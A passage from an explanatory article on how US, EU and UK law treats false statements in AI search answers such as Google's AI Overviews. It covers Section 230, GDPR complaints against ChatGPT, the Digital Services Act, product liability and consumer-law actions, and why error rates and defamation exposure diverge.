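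A warning can help a company in some American cases, but it isn't a general defence. How much it helps probably depends on whether a reader would have seen it beside the false statement, and Common Sense Media found that the notice under AI Overviews doesn't always appear. A company that wants to rely on warnings should record what it displayed with each answer.

### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites and search engines from liability for information that somebody else provides. This is why Google usually can't be sued over a defamatory page in its results. The protection doesn't cover content that a company itself created or developed, even in part.

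In *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that AI-generated content falls outside the protection. Their view is easiest to accept when the model invented the claim. If no website reported a lawsuit against Wolf River, the information did not come from a website. Their view is harder to accept when an overview accurately paraphrases a false page, as with the advice to eat rocks, because Google chose the words but someone else provided the false claim.

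No binding decision has settled the question for AI search. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses Bouck, a ruling that a platform's AI tools may make the platform a creator of content, but other courts don't have to follow it. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Adams to dismiss the Starbuck case. It assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory, so her ruling doesn't help resolve the issue.

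### Other rules, and what they leave out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule in complaints about ChatGPT. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it couldn't correct the mistake. In 2025 it complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children.

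These are complaints, not rulings, so they don't establish what counts as a reasonable step for a language model. The GDPR's accuracy rule also covers only information about living people, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it because they are companies, and a reader who gets the wrong ferry fare can't use it either.

The EU's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that merely host other people's content. The Munich court held that this limit didn't protect Google, because Google had done more than host content. The Act also requires very large search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to public health and elections, and to pay for yearly independent audits. In March 2024 the European Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were managing the risks of generative AI in search, including hallucinations.

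This duty comes closer than the other rules to regulating how often AI answers are wrong, because a high rate of false medical answers could count as a systemic risk even if no individual sued. But the Act sets no threshold, and a company makes the first assessment of its own risks.

A new EU directive on liability for defective products applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was at fault. However, it covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as injury, property damage and lost data, and doesn't cover damage to a company's reputation.

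The directive's introductory text also states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the previous directive to the case of a reader who was injured after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a patient were harmed by following a dangerous dose in an AI Overview, the patient would probably argue that the software was defective, and Google that the dose was only information. Courts have not yet decided which argument is right.

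EU consumer law prohibits companies from misleading people about what they sell, including by leaving out important facts. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings, without requiring the company to reduce the chatbot's mistakes.

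A company can also set a numerical standard for itself by advertising an error rate. Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate, and in 2024 the company settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to explain what any such figure means and how the figure was calculated. A search company avoids this risk if it publishes no error rate, which may be one reason so few search companies publish one.

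In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business "strategic market status", which allows the authority to impose rules on it. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed rules that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and require Google to attribute the content it does use. Better attribution would make errors easier to trace, but it would not stop an overview from misstating what a publisher wrote.

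### One falsehood and the average rate

Suppose a search product gives a million answers about businesses and 99.9% of them are correct, but one wrong answer accuses an honest company of fraud and the product's owner ignores the company's complaint. The product's overall accuracy would not be a defence. The owner could lose a lawsuit in Munich without any finding of fault, and it could lose one in the US if the company proved negligence and its losses.

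Suppose another product is only 85% accurate, the rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews in October 2025. Its 150,000 wrong answers per million are about opening hours, ferry fares and film release dates. They damage nobody's reputation, contain no personal data and injure no one, and the owner has never advertised an accuracy rate. The owner may have broken no rule, even though the product has misled 150 times as many people as the first.

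The difference arises because defamation law protects the person an answer is about, not the person who reads it. Readers who act on bad information often have no claim. In a 1991 US case, two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their suit against its publisher, because the court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

A company can reduce its legal risk without making its product noticeably more accurate. Suppose 90,000 of a million summaries are wrong, and 1,000 of the million accuse someone of a crime or fraud, 200 of them falsely. If the company withholds all 1,000, it removes most of its exposure to defamation suits, but 9.0% of the remaining summaries are still wrong.

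Courts are more likely to ask what happened after a complaint, which a company can also measure. The Munich publishers found a similar overview eight days after they complained. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the Wolf River error, but PPC Land reports that a search still produced it in November 2025, eight months after Wolf River served its complaint. Keene alleges that false statements about him continued until at least late September 2026.

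Google's wording changes from one search to the next, so one search without the false accusation doesn't prove that the error is gone. Even after 300 independent searches without it, by the rule of three it could still appear in up to 1% of searches. If 10,000 people then looked up the company, up to 100 of them could see it.
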